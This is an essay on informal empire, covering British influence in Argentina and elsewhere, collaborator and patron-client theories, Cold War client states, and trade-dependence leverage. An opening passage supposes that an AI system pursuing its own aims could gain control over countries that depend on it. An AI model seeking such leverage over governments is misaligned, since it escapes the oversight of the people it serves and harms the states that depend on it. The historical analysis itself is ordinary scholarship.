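# Informal empire: control through trade, finance and dependence, and whether an AI could exercise it

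## What informal empire means and why powers preferred it to occupation

In an informal empire, an outside power effectively controls some of a country's decisions but leaves the country legally independent. In a formal empire, a foreign state claims sovereignty over a territory and rules it, as Britain did in India. Argentina never had a British governor, but British companies owned much of its railway network, London lenders lent money to its government, and British households ate its beef. In 1929 the British ambassador in Buenos Aires told the Foreign Office that Argentina must count as "an essential part of the British Empire" (quoted in Attard 2022, *Informal Empire*).

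Attard traces the term to Charles Ryle Fay, a Cambridge economic historian. In the early 1930s, when Britain had just given up free trade, Fay asked whether it should favour Canada or Argentina as a trading partner, and described this as a choice between formal and informal empire. By informal empire he meant a commercial relationship that was friendly and mostly outside politics. Two younger Cambridge historians, Gallagher and Robinson (1953), turned the phrase into a claim about power in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, and much of the later debate responds to them.

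AI might also make informal control possible. If a country's offices, banks and army came to rely on AI that only a foreign supplier could provide, a state with a lead in AI, a company that sells it, or an AI system pursuing its own aims might get its way there without occupying the country. Much of the evidence on how likely this is comes from what informal control achieved in the past and how much force backed it.

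### What an occupation costs

Occupation costs are the soldiers, administrators and money a power needs to govern a territory against resistance, plus the losses it suffers. They are partly due to distance. The economist Kenneth Boulding used the term loss-of-strength gradient for the decline in a power's usable force with distance from its base. An army far from home uses much of its strength on ships, depots and guards for its supply lines, so a great power can be evenly matched with a much weaker state on that state's own ground.

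The size of the population matters too. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, added up the soldiers and police in each of several past operations and divided by the population. Writers on counterinsurgency often cite a requirement of 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which comes to 600,000 soldiers for a country of 30 million. They tend to credit the figure to Quinlivan, as The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) does, but his paper set no such requirement. Here are some of his ratios, with the force each would imply in a country of 30 million.

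| Operation | Security forces per 1,000 inhabitants | Same ratio, 30 million people |
|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany, from late 1945 | 2.2 | 66,000 |
| Indian forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 171,000 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 198,000 |
| British forces in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 600,000 |
| British forces in Northern Ireland | about 20 | 600,000 |

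The German figure comes from a country whose army had surrendered and whose people were not fighting back. In Malaya and Northern Ireland the British faced armed insurgents. Even there, foreign soldiers were only part of the force. Of roughly 111,000 full-time security personnel in Malaya, about 71,000 were police and special constables. In U.S. Army doctrine, the ratio also includes the host country's soldiers and police. So a force of 600,000 need not be entirely foreign if enough local people will serve the occupier.

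An occupying power also needs far more soldiers than it keeps abroad, because units have to rotate home. Quinlivan calculated that if an army keeps a fifth of its units abroad on six-month tours, each unit gets 24 months between tours. On that schedule, keeping 600,000 people abroad would require an army of 3 million. He estimated that even at only ten soldiers per 1,000 residents, holding a single city of a million people could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions in 1995.

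The US Army and Marine Corps adopted 20 per 1,000 people as a minimum in their 2006 counterinsurgency field manual, but researchers have since questioned it. McGrath compared seven operations from the past hundred years and found questionable assumptions behind the figure. The Center for Army Analysis, a US Army research office, put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, rising with the level of violence. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Pentagon, fitted a statistical model to 41 counterinsurgencies since the Second World War and estimated a 50% chance of success at 16 per 1,000 and 75% at 40. It counted an operation as a success whenever the insurgents failed to win militarily, and it divided by the population of the fighting zone rather than of the whole country, which helps to explain why other researchers found a weaker link between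 force size and success. (It also sorts the 41 conflicts into groups of 25 and 17, which add up to 42.) If the fighting covers the whole country, these estimates imply a force of between 84,000 and 1.2 million for 30 million people. The 600,000 implied by the field manual is therefore not a precise number, but even the lower end is a large army to deploy with no end date.

Formal rule did not always cost this much. *Widening The Gap*, John Darwin's paper on British imperialism between 1830 and 1880, gives the British garrison in India as 75,000 men, in a country of about 250 million. That is 0.3 British soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. The British could hold India with so few because Indians did most of the soldiering, tax collecting and clerical work, and because no later rising came near the scale of the 1857 revolt. That revolt had shown how resistance could raise the cost of rule, as the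 British garrison afterwards was three times its earlier size.

Victorian governments passed the costs of empire on to the colonies wherever they could. According to Darwin, Indian taxpayers paid for two thirds of the Empire's standing army in peacetime. Where a territory had little trade or farm surplus to tax, the home government had to pay, and it seldom did so for long. Frontier wars in the eastern Cape and New Zealand took thousands of troops and millions of pounds. British ministers never tried to absorb China because they thought it would be, in Darwin's words, "impossibly burdensome".

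During the 1846 debates on free trade, the liberal politician Edward Buller told the House of Commons that under free trade foreign nations would become valuable colonies "without imposing on us the responsibility of governing them". Attard thinks Buller was unusual in saying this so bluntly. Lord Salisbury was similarly wary of the burden in 1888, when he was prime minister and missionaries wanted his help in Nyasaland, now Malawi. He said Britain would be "risking tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain".

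### The imperialism of free trade

Before 1953 most historians divided the Victorian age at about 1880. They thought British politicians had believed in free trade and cared little for colonies until then, and had afterwards lost faith in free trade and seized territory. Critics of empire such as J. A. Hobson and Lenin disliked the politics of the imperial historians but accepted the same division. Gallagher and Robinson began with facts this account omitted. In the ten years from 1841, when British politicians were supposedly indifferent to colonies, Britain took Hong Kong, New Zealand, Natal and two large provinces of India, Sind and the Punjab, among other places.

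Their explanation was that historians had looked only at the coloured parts of the map, which was like judging an iceberg by what shows above the water. Most British business abroad was outside the formal empire. By 1880 British investors had built up £1,187 million of credit overseas, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire. By 1913 the total had reached £3,975 million, with a little under half inside the empire. Latin America, where Britain governed very little, held £999 million, over a quarter of the total. The empire did not buy much more than a third of Britain's exports in any year of the century. Nearly 70% of the more than twenty million people who left the British Isles between 1812 and 1914 went to places outside the empire.

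Those numbers establish where the money and the people went. For the claim about control Gallagher and Robinson needed a mechanism, and they supplied one. British industry kept needing new customers and suppliers, so merchants and investors went out to find them. What they needed on arrival was security: open ports, enforceable contracts, a government that would last. If local politics provided this, London had no reason to act. British governments used power only where local politics failed to provide it, and only where the country was weak enough for pressure to work. Once a satisfactory government was in place the pressure slackened, since the local people who now lived off foreign trade worked to preserve the conditions for it. (Robinson later built a theory of collaboration around these local partners.)

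A long absence of gunboats can therefore be a sign of success. This part of the argument is clever, but it also calls for caution, because both intervention and its absence support the thesis. Gallagher and Robinson need independent evidence that British power was the reason a government gave no trouble, and they have it in a few of their cases.

Brazil in 1810 is the clearest example of informal empire. The British navy had carried the Portuguese royal family to Rio de Janeiro after the family's breach with Napoleon. The British representative used the family's gratitude to extract a permanent trade treaty that taxed British goods at a lower rate than goods from Portugal itself. In southern Africa, British governments did without formal rule over the Boer republics between 1852 and 1877, but kept them dependent on British ports by denying them access to the Indian Ocean. Britain annexed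 Natal, kept the Boers out of Delagoa Bay and St Lucia Bay, and in 1860 blocked a union of the two republics.

More often the instrument was a treaty of free trade and friendship that a weaker state signed willingly or under pressure. Persia, the Ottoman Empire and Japan all signed such treaties between 1836 and 1861. Force indirectly backed many of them, but it did not work on every state. Russian grain was very useful to Britain, but the tsar's government refused free trade and Britain could not compel it. British traders and diplomats turned to developing Ottoman grain instead, because the government in Constantinople was easier to pressure.

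Britain treated formal rule as a last resort. Gallagher and Robinson summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". They found that ministers in the 1880s tried one expedient after another to avoid annexing African territory. One was to recognise a Portuguese or German claim in exchange for free access for British merchants, which left the other government to pay for ruling. Another was to license a private company to govern. The historians' example of a plan that went wrong is Egypt, where British troops landed in 1882 intending to restore a friendly government and leave, but stayed. They attributed the switch to formal rule in tropical Africa generally to competition from other European powers and a shortage of large, strong local states through which London could work.

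They also described cases where informal control failed. In the United States, British demand had turned the cotton South into something like a colonial economy, and investors hoped to do the same with the Midwest. Southern planters had strong reasons to support open trade with Britain, but the industrial parts of the country won the tariffs they wanted. American strength also blocked British attempts to make dependencies of Texas, Mexico and Central America. Heavy investment and a friendly class of exporters could not give Britain control over the policy of a politically strong country.

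Britain fought two wars in China, beginning in 1840 and 1857, and obtained treaty ports where British merchants were exempt from Chinese courts and taxes, along with a customs service under European supervisors. Gunboats patrolled the coast and rivers, but the commercial return was poor. Darwin puts Chinese exports at £19 million in 1867 and £21.4 million in the late 1880s, and counts scarcely 2,000 Western residents in Shanghai, the largest centre of Western trade. Chinese merchant networks were so strong that foreigners could not move inland without Chinese agents. The wars had also strained the government in Peking so much that Britain ended up propping it up, because British trade depended on order.

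### Objections from the evidence and from the word

The economic historian D. C. M. Platt attacked the thesis in articles of 1968 and 1973. He denied that the mid-Victorian state pursued an imperialism of free trade, and his 1973 article focused on the years from 1830 to 1860. Darwin's figures give Platt some support. In 1840, 40% of British exports went to Europe, 40% to the Americas, 14% to Asia and 3% to Africa. British investment overseas was fairly modest until the 1880s, and after 1870 most of the investment outside Europe went to the United States, Canada, Australasia and Argentina. In the 1870s, the lobbies for a forward policy in China were small enough for the Foreign Office to ignore.

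Darwin also doubts that Britain had a consistent policy. Governments ruled out expansion in New Zealand in 1838 and accepted it by 1840. They pushed the South African frontier forward, pulled it back, and did the same again a generation later. Officials in India annexed land against orders from London and were praised afterwards. Missionaries, settlers, soldiers and anti-slavery campaigners all drew Britain into places for reasons that had little to do with trade. This history weakens the claim that officials calmly chose the cheapest method of control in each case, but it does less to weaken the simpler claim that British influence reached well beyond British territory.

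Other critics accept the influence but object to calling it empire. Martin Lynn, who studied West Africa, thought the problem "less empirical than conceptual", a matter of how much informal imperialism it takes to add up to imperialism. The question arises in West Africa because British palm-oil merchants traded along the coast on credit, some hardly setting foot on shore, while African states and middlemen kept them out of the interior. Harry Ferns, a Canadian historian of Argentina, wrote that if imperialism means control through the use of political power, the verdict on Britain in Argentina is "Not Guilty". Thompson (1992), in *Informal Empire?*, concluded that Britain's informal empire there was in essence a myth. By 2008 he had softened this view without retracting it, allowing that the idea was "still worth debating".

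A. G. Hopkins, a historian of the British and American empires, takes a position between these camps. In 2007 he wrote that historians now needed the notion of informal empire, but that its usefulness had limits. He had earlier defended a version of it for Argentina, using the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between relational and structural power. Relational power is the power to make another country do something it would not otherwise do. Structural power is the power to set the rules and customs under which everyone trades and borrows. On this view, London's control of credit and shipping could constrain a government even if no British minister ever issued it a demand.

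Attard, reviewing seventy years of this debate, thinks the critics were objecting to one word being applied to too many situations. He distinguishes two things that Gallagher and Robinson treated as one. The first is action by the British state, such as sending warships or imposing treaties, and the second is the influence that arises when the leading groups of a self-governing country want British markets and money. China is mainly an example of the first and Argentina of the second. Gallagher himself seems to have seen the problem, since in his 1974 lectures he spoke of a "British world system", with the colonies as the tip of the iceberg.

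Another objection is to the claim that powers preferred informal control. Darwin argued in 1997 that informal empire was the most influence Victorian governments could exert in these places, and less than they would have liked. He called it "a pragmatic acceptance of limited power". In some cases Britain chose not to occupy, and in others it lacked the power to. Salisbury could probably have taken Nyasaland in 1888 but thought it a bad bargain. In East Asia, Russia and France limited what Britain could do by the 1850s, and in Latin America a British fleet could blockade a port for a while but do little more. The two kinds of case are hard to tell apart because a power that cannot occupy a place behaves like one that chooses not to, and ministers are unlikely to have said publicly which was true.

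### A working test, and Argentina

One can ask whether control existed without first settling what to call it. Informal control exists over a given decision when the weaker government does something it would otherwise refuse to do and could not bear the consequences of refusing.

Asking what the government would otherwise have done excludes cases where both sides want the same thing. Asking what it would lose by refusing excludes ordinary bargains, where a government gives up something it values for a good offer but could have walked away. This loss is the exit cost, meaning what the dependent side would lose by breaking the relationship and using its best alternative. The Brazilian treaty of 1810 passes both tests. It is hard to imagine a Portuguese court freely taxing Portuguese goods more heavily than British ones, and a court in exile that relied on the British navy could hardly refuse.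 American tariffs fail, since Congress refused what British exporters wanted and the country prospered.

The test will miss some control. The sociologist Steven Lukes defined a kind of power that keeps conflicts off the agenda, so that the weaker party never notices that its interests differ from the stronger party's. A government under that kind of power never tries to refuse. The test also always involves a guess about what a government would have done under other circumstances, so the best evidence comes from moments when a government did try to refuse.

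In Argentina, Britain first tried conquest, but the defenders of Buenos Aires drove out its 1806 expedition. By 1824 George Canning, the foreign secretary, was relying on commerce, and wrote of newly independent Spanish America that "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English". Britain recognised Buenos Aires by signing a commercial treaty with it. Then the investment boom collapsed in 1827, the people of the interior rose against the port, and General Juan Manuel de Rosas came to power. His designs on Montevideo threw the Río de la Plata into chaos and closed the river to commerce. The British intervened directly several times in the 1840s to reopen it, but armed force did not give them control. Rosas could bear the losses and refused to give way for years. Gallagher and Robinson attribute his fall in 1852 more to the attraction of British trade than to anything the British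 government had done.

In the decades up to 1914, by contrast, there is little sign that Argentina's governments did anything they would otherwise have refused, although the country had come to depend heavily on Britain. Argentina doubled its exports in the 1880s and increased its foreign debt sevenfold, and breaking with Britain would by then have meant losing its main source of capital and a vital market. Attard judges that local leaders welcomed trade and investment of their own accord, so British power had no barriers to break down. Where interests did diverge, Argentine landowners often came out ahead. Thompson points to the paper currency, which brought windfalls to ranchers who sold meat and hides for foreign money and made imports more expensive for everyone else. British manufacturers who sold to Argentina can hardly have wanted that.

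The debt crisis of 1890 is harder to interpret. Barings, a London bank with large Argentine commitments, nearly collapsed. Thompson argues that measures by the Argentine finance minister, together with a proposal to buy back the Buenos Aires waterworks from its British owners, did as much to save the bank as the Bank of England did. Argentina may have been obeying Britain, or it may have been protecting its own credit. It still defaulted in 1891, and Gallagher and Robinson thought Britain had no need for a "brusque or peremptory" response because Argentine governments went on cooperating.

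In 1916 the Radical Civic Union won the presidency after pledging to end Argentina's reliance on meat and grain exports and foreign capital. It held office until 1930 and did not carry out the pledge. Thompson cites a domestic explanation, that no powerful group in Argentina stood to gain from protecting local industry. Gallagher and Robinson would answer that these groups owed their power to foreign trade. They may be right, and this is the central question in the dispute over Argentina. If British trade shaped the governing class, then asking what the government would "otherwise" have done means imagining a different ruling class, which archival evidence can't settle. The test as worded takes the government as it was, and by that test these years do not count as a case of control.

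The strongest case that Britain controlled Argentina comes from the 1930s. In 1932 Britain gave preference to producers within the Empire, and Argentina risked losing its beef market there. Under the Roca–Runciman pact of 1933, Argentina cut tariffs on British goods and promised favourable treatment of British companies in return for a secure share of that market. Argentina would probably have refused these terms if it had had other buyers, but it had few during the Depression. Britain obtained the agreement without sending warships. The dependence was partly mutual. The ambassador who had claimed Argentina for the Empire in 1929 had added, "We cannot get on without her, nor she without us." In 1948 Juan Perón's government bought the British-owned railways.

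## Local collaborators and client governments

British business did well in Argentina for decades largely because Argentine ranchers and ministers also gained from the connection. Ronald Robinson developed a general theory of such arrangements in a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He argued that Europeans could seldom have afforded their empires by force alone, and that they controlled other countries through bargains with local elites. He called these partners collaborators, a word historians use here without the moral charge it took on in the Second World War. The idea goes back to 1953, when Gallagher and Robinson listed "the readiness of its rulers to collaborate" among the things that decided how tightly Britain held a region. According to Attard, collaboration made both formal and informal empire work.

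A European government, or its bankers and merchants, offered a ruling group things it could not easily get at home, such as loans, weapons, export markets or help against a rival. In return the group kept the ports open, paid the debts and maintained order. Robinson pointed out that such a ruler also had to keep a second bargain with his own society. That bargain mattered more because the foreigners valued him only for his authority at home. If they demanded too much, he had less to share among his followers, and his opponents could accuse him of selling the country. He then had to defy the foreigners or risk losing power. If he fell, they had to choose between leaving and ruling the country themselves. Egypt before the British occupation of 1882 was one of his examples.

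Robinson called his theory "excentric" because he traced many annexations to the breakdown of local bargains rather than to a change of mood in London. The theory is hard to test on annexations alone, since a historian can always conclude that a bargain had failed. Better evidence comes from what patrons asked for and what they got while the bargain held. Since 1945, researchers have been able to look for such evidence in client governments, which are legally independent but rely on an outside patron to stay in power.

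### Why a patron cannot simply give orders

A patron usually cannot see everything its client does. If a Roman governor paid a chieftain to stop raids across the border and a large raid got through, the governor might not know whether the chieftain had ignored it or had bad luck. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the patron) depends on work by another (the agent, here the client) that it cannot fully observe.

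In each period of the model, the patron first decides whether to intervene. If it stays out, the client privately chooses either to work at keeping order, which takes effort, or to shirk. Then a disturbance of random size occurs, such as a riot or a raid. Large disturbances are less likely if the client worked, but they can still happen. If the patron intervenes, it deals with disturbances itself and chooses how much extra force to use, such as a curfew on a whole region when only a few neighbourhoods riot. Extra force hurts both the patron and the client and does little to prevent disturbances. Padró i Miquel and Yared assume that both sides are better off when the client works than when the patron intervenes, and that the patron would rather intervene than rely on a client who shirks.

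If a patron and its client dealt with each other only once, the client would shirk, so the patron would take over. When they expect a long relationship, the patron can get the client to work by threatening to intervene after large disturbances, but it has to carry out the threat from time to time. In the model's peaceful phases the client is working, so the disturbance that triggers an intervention is bad luck. The patron still punishes the client, because a client who expected forgiveness would stop working.

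Punishment costs the patron too. If it could bind itself in advance, it would threaten an intervention that never ended, because that would give the client the strongest reason to work. But once it was paying for such an intervention it would rather stop, and the client knows this. The following condition limits the extra force it can credibly use:

A × i ≤ β × (V_next − V_direct)

Here i is the amount of extra force and A is how much each unit reduces the patron's payoff. V_next is the payoff the patron expects from the next period onwards if it carries out the punishment, and V_direct is the payoff from permanently running the place itself. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the patron gives the next period relative to this one. The patron will punish harshly only if it expects the client to be back at work soon afterwards, so a harsh punishment has to be short. Past a certain point,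 using more force shortens the intervention so much that the client suffers less overall.

Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate the model with the early Roman Empire, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars, where interventions were temporary, repeated and, to many outsiders, excessive. These examples fit the model but do not test it. In the model, punishment hurts the client but never brings the patron's enemy to power, although patrons of weak governments worry that it might.

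### What CIA-backed governments bought

The best measurement of what client governments deliver comes from Cold War trade. *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) uses histories of the CIA, most of them based on declassified documents, to identify every country and year between 1947 and 1989 in which the CIA had installed the leader or was covertly helping him stay in power. The CIA's methods ranged from propaganda and campaign money to coups, such as the one in Guatemala in 1954. Chile counts from 1964 to 1970 under Eduardo Frei, whose campaign the CIA had funded, and from 1973 to 1988 under Augusto Pinochet, but not in 1971 and 1972, when Salvador Allende was president. Angola never counts, because the rebels the CIA backed there never took power. Of 166 countries, 51 counted in at least one year, and the typical country among them counted for 21 years.

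Berger and colleagues then compared each country's imports from the United States, relative to the size of its economy, in the marked and unmarked years. They controlled for worldwide changes from year to year, national income, Soviet interventions and trade costs, among other things. Imports from the United States were about 34% higher in the marked years, and the standard error implies a range from about 8% to 66%. The estimate is 0.293 on a logarithmic scale, and Berger and colleagues read such coefficients directly as percentages, which gives about 29%. Total imports did not change, so American goods replaced goods from elsewhere. The countries did not sell detectably more to the United States.

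The increase in imports from the United States was largest in goods where the country had a comparative disadvantage, meaning those its firms were relatively poor at producing for export. If the CIA's involvement had only made trade with America cheaper, the strong American industries should have gained most. The effect also grew with the government's share of the economy and was close to zero where that share was smallest, which suggests that governments were buying the goods. Imports from other Western countries did not rise, as they might have if the new leaders had just been friendlier to capitalism. American aid and export loans did rise, but they account for at most 16% of the effect.

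In one check, Berger and colleagues looked only at the changes as a spell began and ended. The estimate fell to 0.085 and was not statistically significant at the 10% level. They expected a smaller number, since the CIA was active for only part of those years. The estimate could also have fallen because the main one had picked up some slower change in these countries, although controlling for earlier trends did not remove the main result.

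"Commercial Imperialism?" also considers whether the CIA's stake in a regime could have given that regime a hold over the United States. It finds this unlikely to be the main explanation, because these countries bought more from America without selling more to it. That is a fair reply on trade, but the same governments also received more aid, weapons and loans, which a client with a hold over its patron would ask for.

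These purchases probably count as control, because a government that relied on the CIA to stay in office was buying goods it would otherwise have bought elsewhere. But changing suppliers is a small concession, which a ruler can usually make without losing allies at home.

### How often client governments complied

American officials asked for much more from the governments they fought alongside. The *Conclusion* to *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), by the political scientist Elias, reports how often they got it. Elias studied nine wars since 1945 in which a foreign power fought insurgents on behalf of a local government and lost at least a thousand troops (Porter 2019, *Coercing an Ally*). For five of the wars, she had enough documents to list 460 individual requests and check the outcome of each. The five were the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and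 India's intervention in Sri Lanka.

Local governments carried out about a third of the requests, partly carried out another third and left the rest undone. The proportions were similar from war to war. *The USA in Afghanistan* (2020), another chapter of the book, lists 148 American requests between 2001 and 2011, on matters such as corruption, drugs and development programmes.

*The Critical Ally*, Elias's doctoral dissertation, argues that a client's response depends on whether it wants the same thing as the patron and whether the patron could do the job alone. If both want a road cleared of insurgents and the patron, such as the United States, can clear it alone, the client has good reason to leave the job to the patron. If the client dislikes a policy that the patron could carry out alone, it tends to take part to avoid being bypassed. According to a note on Elias's book from PRIO, a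 peace research institute in Oslo, this is the only situation in which the patron has significant leverage. The patron has little to threaten the client with when the client dislikes a policy that only the client can carry out, such as dismissing a corrupt governor who is also a political ally. A colonial official could have dismissed the governor himself. Elias notes in the book's introduction that even nominal legal sovereignty gives local partners political openings in counterinsurgency wars.

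A third is probably too high as a measure of control, because the client already wanted to do some of the things requested. It also leaves out anything the client did without waiting to be asked, and counts a minor administrative change the same as a change of army commander. Elias also found that compliance made little difference to who won. The patrons' advice was not always good, and a capable government like Sri Lanka's could fight insurgents effectively while ignoring it.

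### Reverse leverage in South Vietnam

Some clients gain bargaining power from their own weakness, which is called reverse leverage. If a government would fall without its patron, and the patron cannot accept that, the patron's threat to withdraw support is not believable. The client can refuse reforms and still ask for more money and troops. Elias told Porter that local allies hold back because the foreign army will one day leave, and the insurgents may then take revenge on those who helped it.

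South Vietnam depended on American aid but had leverage over the United States for most of the war. In late 1961 the Kennedy administration asked President Ngo Dinh Diem for political reforms in return for more help against the communist insurgency. Diem conceded little and got the help anyway. In October 1963 Kennedy suspended part of the aid. South Vietnamese generals took this as encouragement, overthrew Diem on 1 November and killed him the next day. More coups followed, and by 1965 the United States was sending combat troops to keep the Saigon government from collapse. The one serious punishment the United States imposed had contributed to Diem's overthrow and left it with a larger burden. By 1969 it had more than half a million troops in the country.

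South Vietnam's government cooperated more with the United States when it was frightened of the communists. Elias finds in *The USA in Vietnam* that its compliance with American requests rose sharply after the Tet Offensive of January 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across the country.

In the autumn of 1972 President Nguyen Van Thieu rejected a draft peace agreement that would have left North Vietnamese troops in the South. Richard Nixon sent him large shipments of weapons and promised to respond if the North broke the agreement, but Thieu still objected. In January 1973 Nixon told him that the United States would sign without him if necessary and would then end aid, and Thieu gave way. Most American soldiers had gone home by then, so Nixon could credibly act alone, and Elias expects a patron to have leverage in that situation. The last American combat troops left in March 1973.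 Congress then cut the aid, and North Vietnamese forces took Saigon in April 1975.

Robinson's second bargain had also failed. According to *Saigon War Politics, 1968–1975* (2025), the government's loss of legitimacy among its own anti-communist citizens was decisive for the outcome of the war. After Tet, bitter political and religious rivals formed coalitions against the communists, but Thieu wasted their support by monopolising power. Robinson's theory only partly fits, since Thieu seems to have lost their support more through his own conduct than through obedience to the Americans. American backing may have made it easier for him to do without it.

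The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak in 2010 and 2011. Elias found more free-riding there than in the other wars she studied. The Afghan government fell in August 2021, before the last American soldiers had left.

### Governments installed from outside

A patron might try to avoid these problems by choosing the government itself. *Forced to Be Free?*, by Monten and Downes, examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power replaced another country's regime. Sponsoring elections and similar reforms led to democracy only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. A policy brief based on this work, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

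Alexander Downes, quoted in The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011), writes that installing pliable dictators is in the intervener's interest. But they often turn out less pliable than their patrons hoped. Downes and O'Rourke found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that replacing a regime damaged relations between the intervener and the target more often than it improved them. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) extended the study to two centuries of cases. He found that regime change made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and did not reduce the chance of conflict between the two countries. His explanation, which is close to Robinson's, is that an imposed leader answers to both a foreign patron and people at home, and what satisfies one usually angers the other.

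*Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay on the history site Bunk, reports that more than 40% of countries where a foreign power changed the regime had a civil war within ten years. Some of them would have had a civil war anyway, since foreign powers often intervene in countries that are already unstable.

These findings seem to conflict with the rise in American exports that Berger and colleagues measured, but the two studies count different things. The trade study includes leaders whom the CIA supported without having installed them. It also stops counting a country once the CIA-backed leader falls, so the measured effect excludes whatever his successors did to American interests.

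## Unequal trade dependence and control of network chokepoints

Britain got what it wanted from Argentina in 1933 without a client government there, because it bought so much of the country's beef. The economist Albert Hirschman developed a general theory of this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His immediate subject was the pressure Germany put on its neighbours before the Second World War.

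### How trade turns into leverage

Hirschman described two ways trade can make a state stronger. Imports can supply its army and industry, which he called the supply effect. The state can also gain power over countries that need its trade, which he called the influence effect. Any government can stop its own merchants from dealing with a given country, so every trading country can threaten its partners with a cutoff. In his account, the threat grows with the partner's total gain from the trade and with how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade stopped.

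Trade between two countries can matter much more to one than to the other. In 1938 Germany took 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Ending that trade would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany. Both countries gained from it, but mutual benefits need not be symmetrical, a point of Hirschman's that *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises.

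Adam Smith had also worried about political dependence on one trading partner, but he blamed it on government meddling. Under free trade, he thought, British commerce would run "in a great number of small channels" and nobody would need to fear the closing of one. Hirschman doubted that trade would spread out like this, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated it was. The modern version is the sum of the squares of each partner's share of a country's trade. Four equal partners give 0.25, while one partner with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. Competition authorities now use this measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

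Hirschman also expected exporters who sell mainly to one foreign buyer to lobby for good relations with that buyer's government. These exporters resemble Robinson's collaborators, except that no foreign official has to make a deal with them.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea of exit cost in their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*. A country's sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts before its government and firms change anything. Its vulnerability is how much the disruption still hurts after they have done what they can. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil, and a price rise hurts both equally at first. Only a country that can't switch to domestic fuel at moderate cost is vulnerable. Vulnerability gives a government that threatens a cut-off lasting leverage, while sensitivity alone gives it a few months in which the target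 may panic.

### What losing a supplier costs

Economists can put numbers on this. Suppose a country buys from many suppliers, and one of them, with a share s of its spending, stops selling. The damage depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch. If σ is 5, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to the others cuts its relative sales by about 5%. The standard trade model combines the suppliers' prices into a cost of living, P:

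P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

Each p is a supplier's price and each a reflects how much buyers like its goods. A supplier's share of the sum in brackets equals its share of spending. Withdrawing has the same effect as raising the price without limit, and when σ is above 1 this takes the supplier's term to zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and P rises. Real income is money income divided by P, so it falls by

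loss = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

In 2012 the economists Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare showed that a wide class of trade models gives an expression of this form for a country that loses all its foreign trade.

| Supplier's share of spending | Loss at σ = 1.5 | Loss at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 75% | 16% |
| 80% | 96% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 44% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 68% |

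Losing a supplier with 5% of spending does as much damage at σ = 1.5 as losing one with about a third of spending does at σ = 5, so how hard the goods are to replace can matter more than how much of them a country buys. Substitution gets easier with time, so the two columns can describe one country at different dates. It might lose 9.8% in the first months (its sensitivity) and 1.3% once its firms have found other suppliers (its vulnerability).

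The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can fill the extra orders at their old prices, which they often cannot do in a crisis. It also fails when σ is 1 or less, because buyers then need at least a little of every good, and losing one completely brings income to zero. For such goods it is more useful to estimate the effect of a partial cut.

For small shares, the loss is close to s/(σ − 1). The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang use a similar measure of leverage in *International Power* (2025). They average the share of the target's imports that comes from the threatening country across sectors, giving more weight to sectors where switching is hard. Because the target can threaten to retaliate, they compare the two countries' leverage over each other. Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), an article on their work, reports that China has more of this power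 than its size would suggest and the United States has less. Trade deficits seem to matter little. In the regressions of *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), adding the trade balance typically explained about an additional thousandth of the variation in power between countries.

### Why a small alternative helps

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger measure power by what a target will put up with. Their definition in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025) is close to the working test applied to Argentina. The target compares two outcomes. It can comply, pay the cost of whatever is demanded and keep the relationship, or it can refuse and live with the punishment. It complies if

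cost of the demand ≤ value of the relationship − value of the best alternative

The weaker side's exit cost limits what the stronger side can demand. A harsher threat raises this limit, and so does a reward for compliance. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) calls the limit Micro-Power. It uses Macro-Power for the value of the demanded action to the country demanding it, which can be far more than the action costs the target. When the United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, each European buyer considered only its own costs. But telecom technology is worth less when fewer countries adopt it, so Huawei's equipment also became less attractive in countries the United States could not pressure directly.

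A government gains more from controlling several inputs and threatening to cut them off together, which Clayton and colleagues call a joint threat. In the loss formula with σ = 5, losing a supplier with 45% of spending causes a loss of about 14%. Losing two such suppliers at once causes a loss of 44%, well over twice as much, because each was the main replacement for the other. The same effect gives a government a reason to recruit allies before a cut-off.

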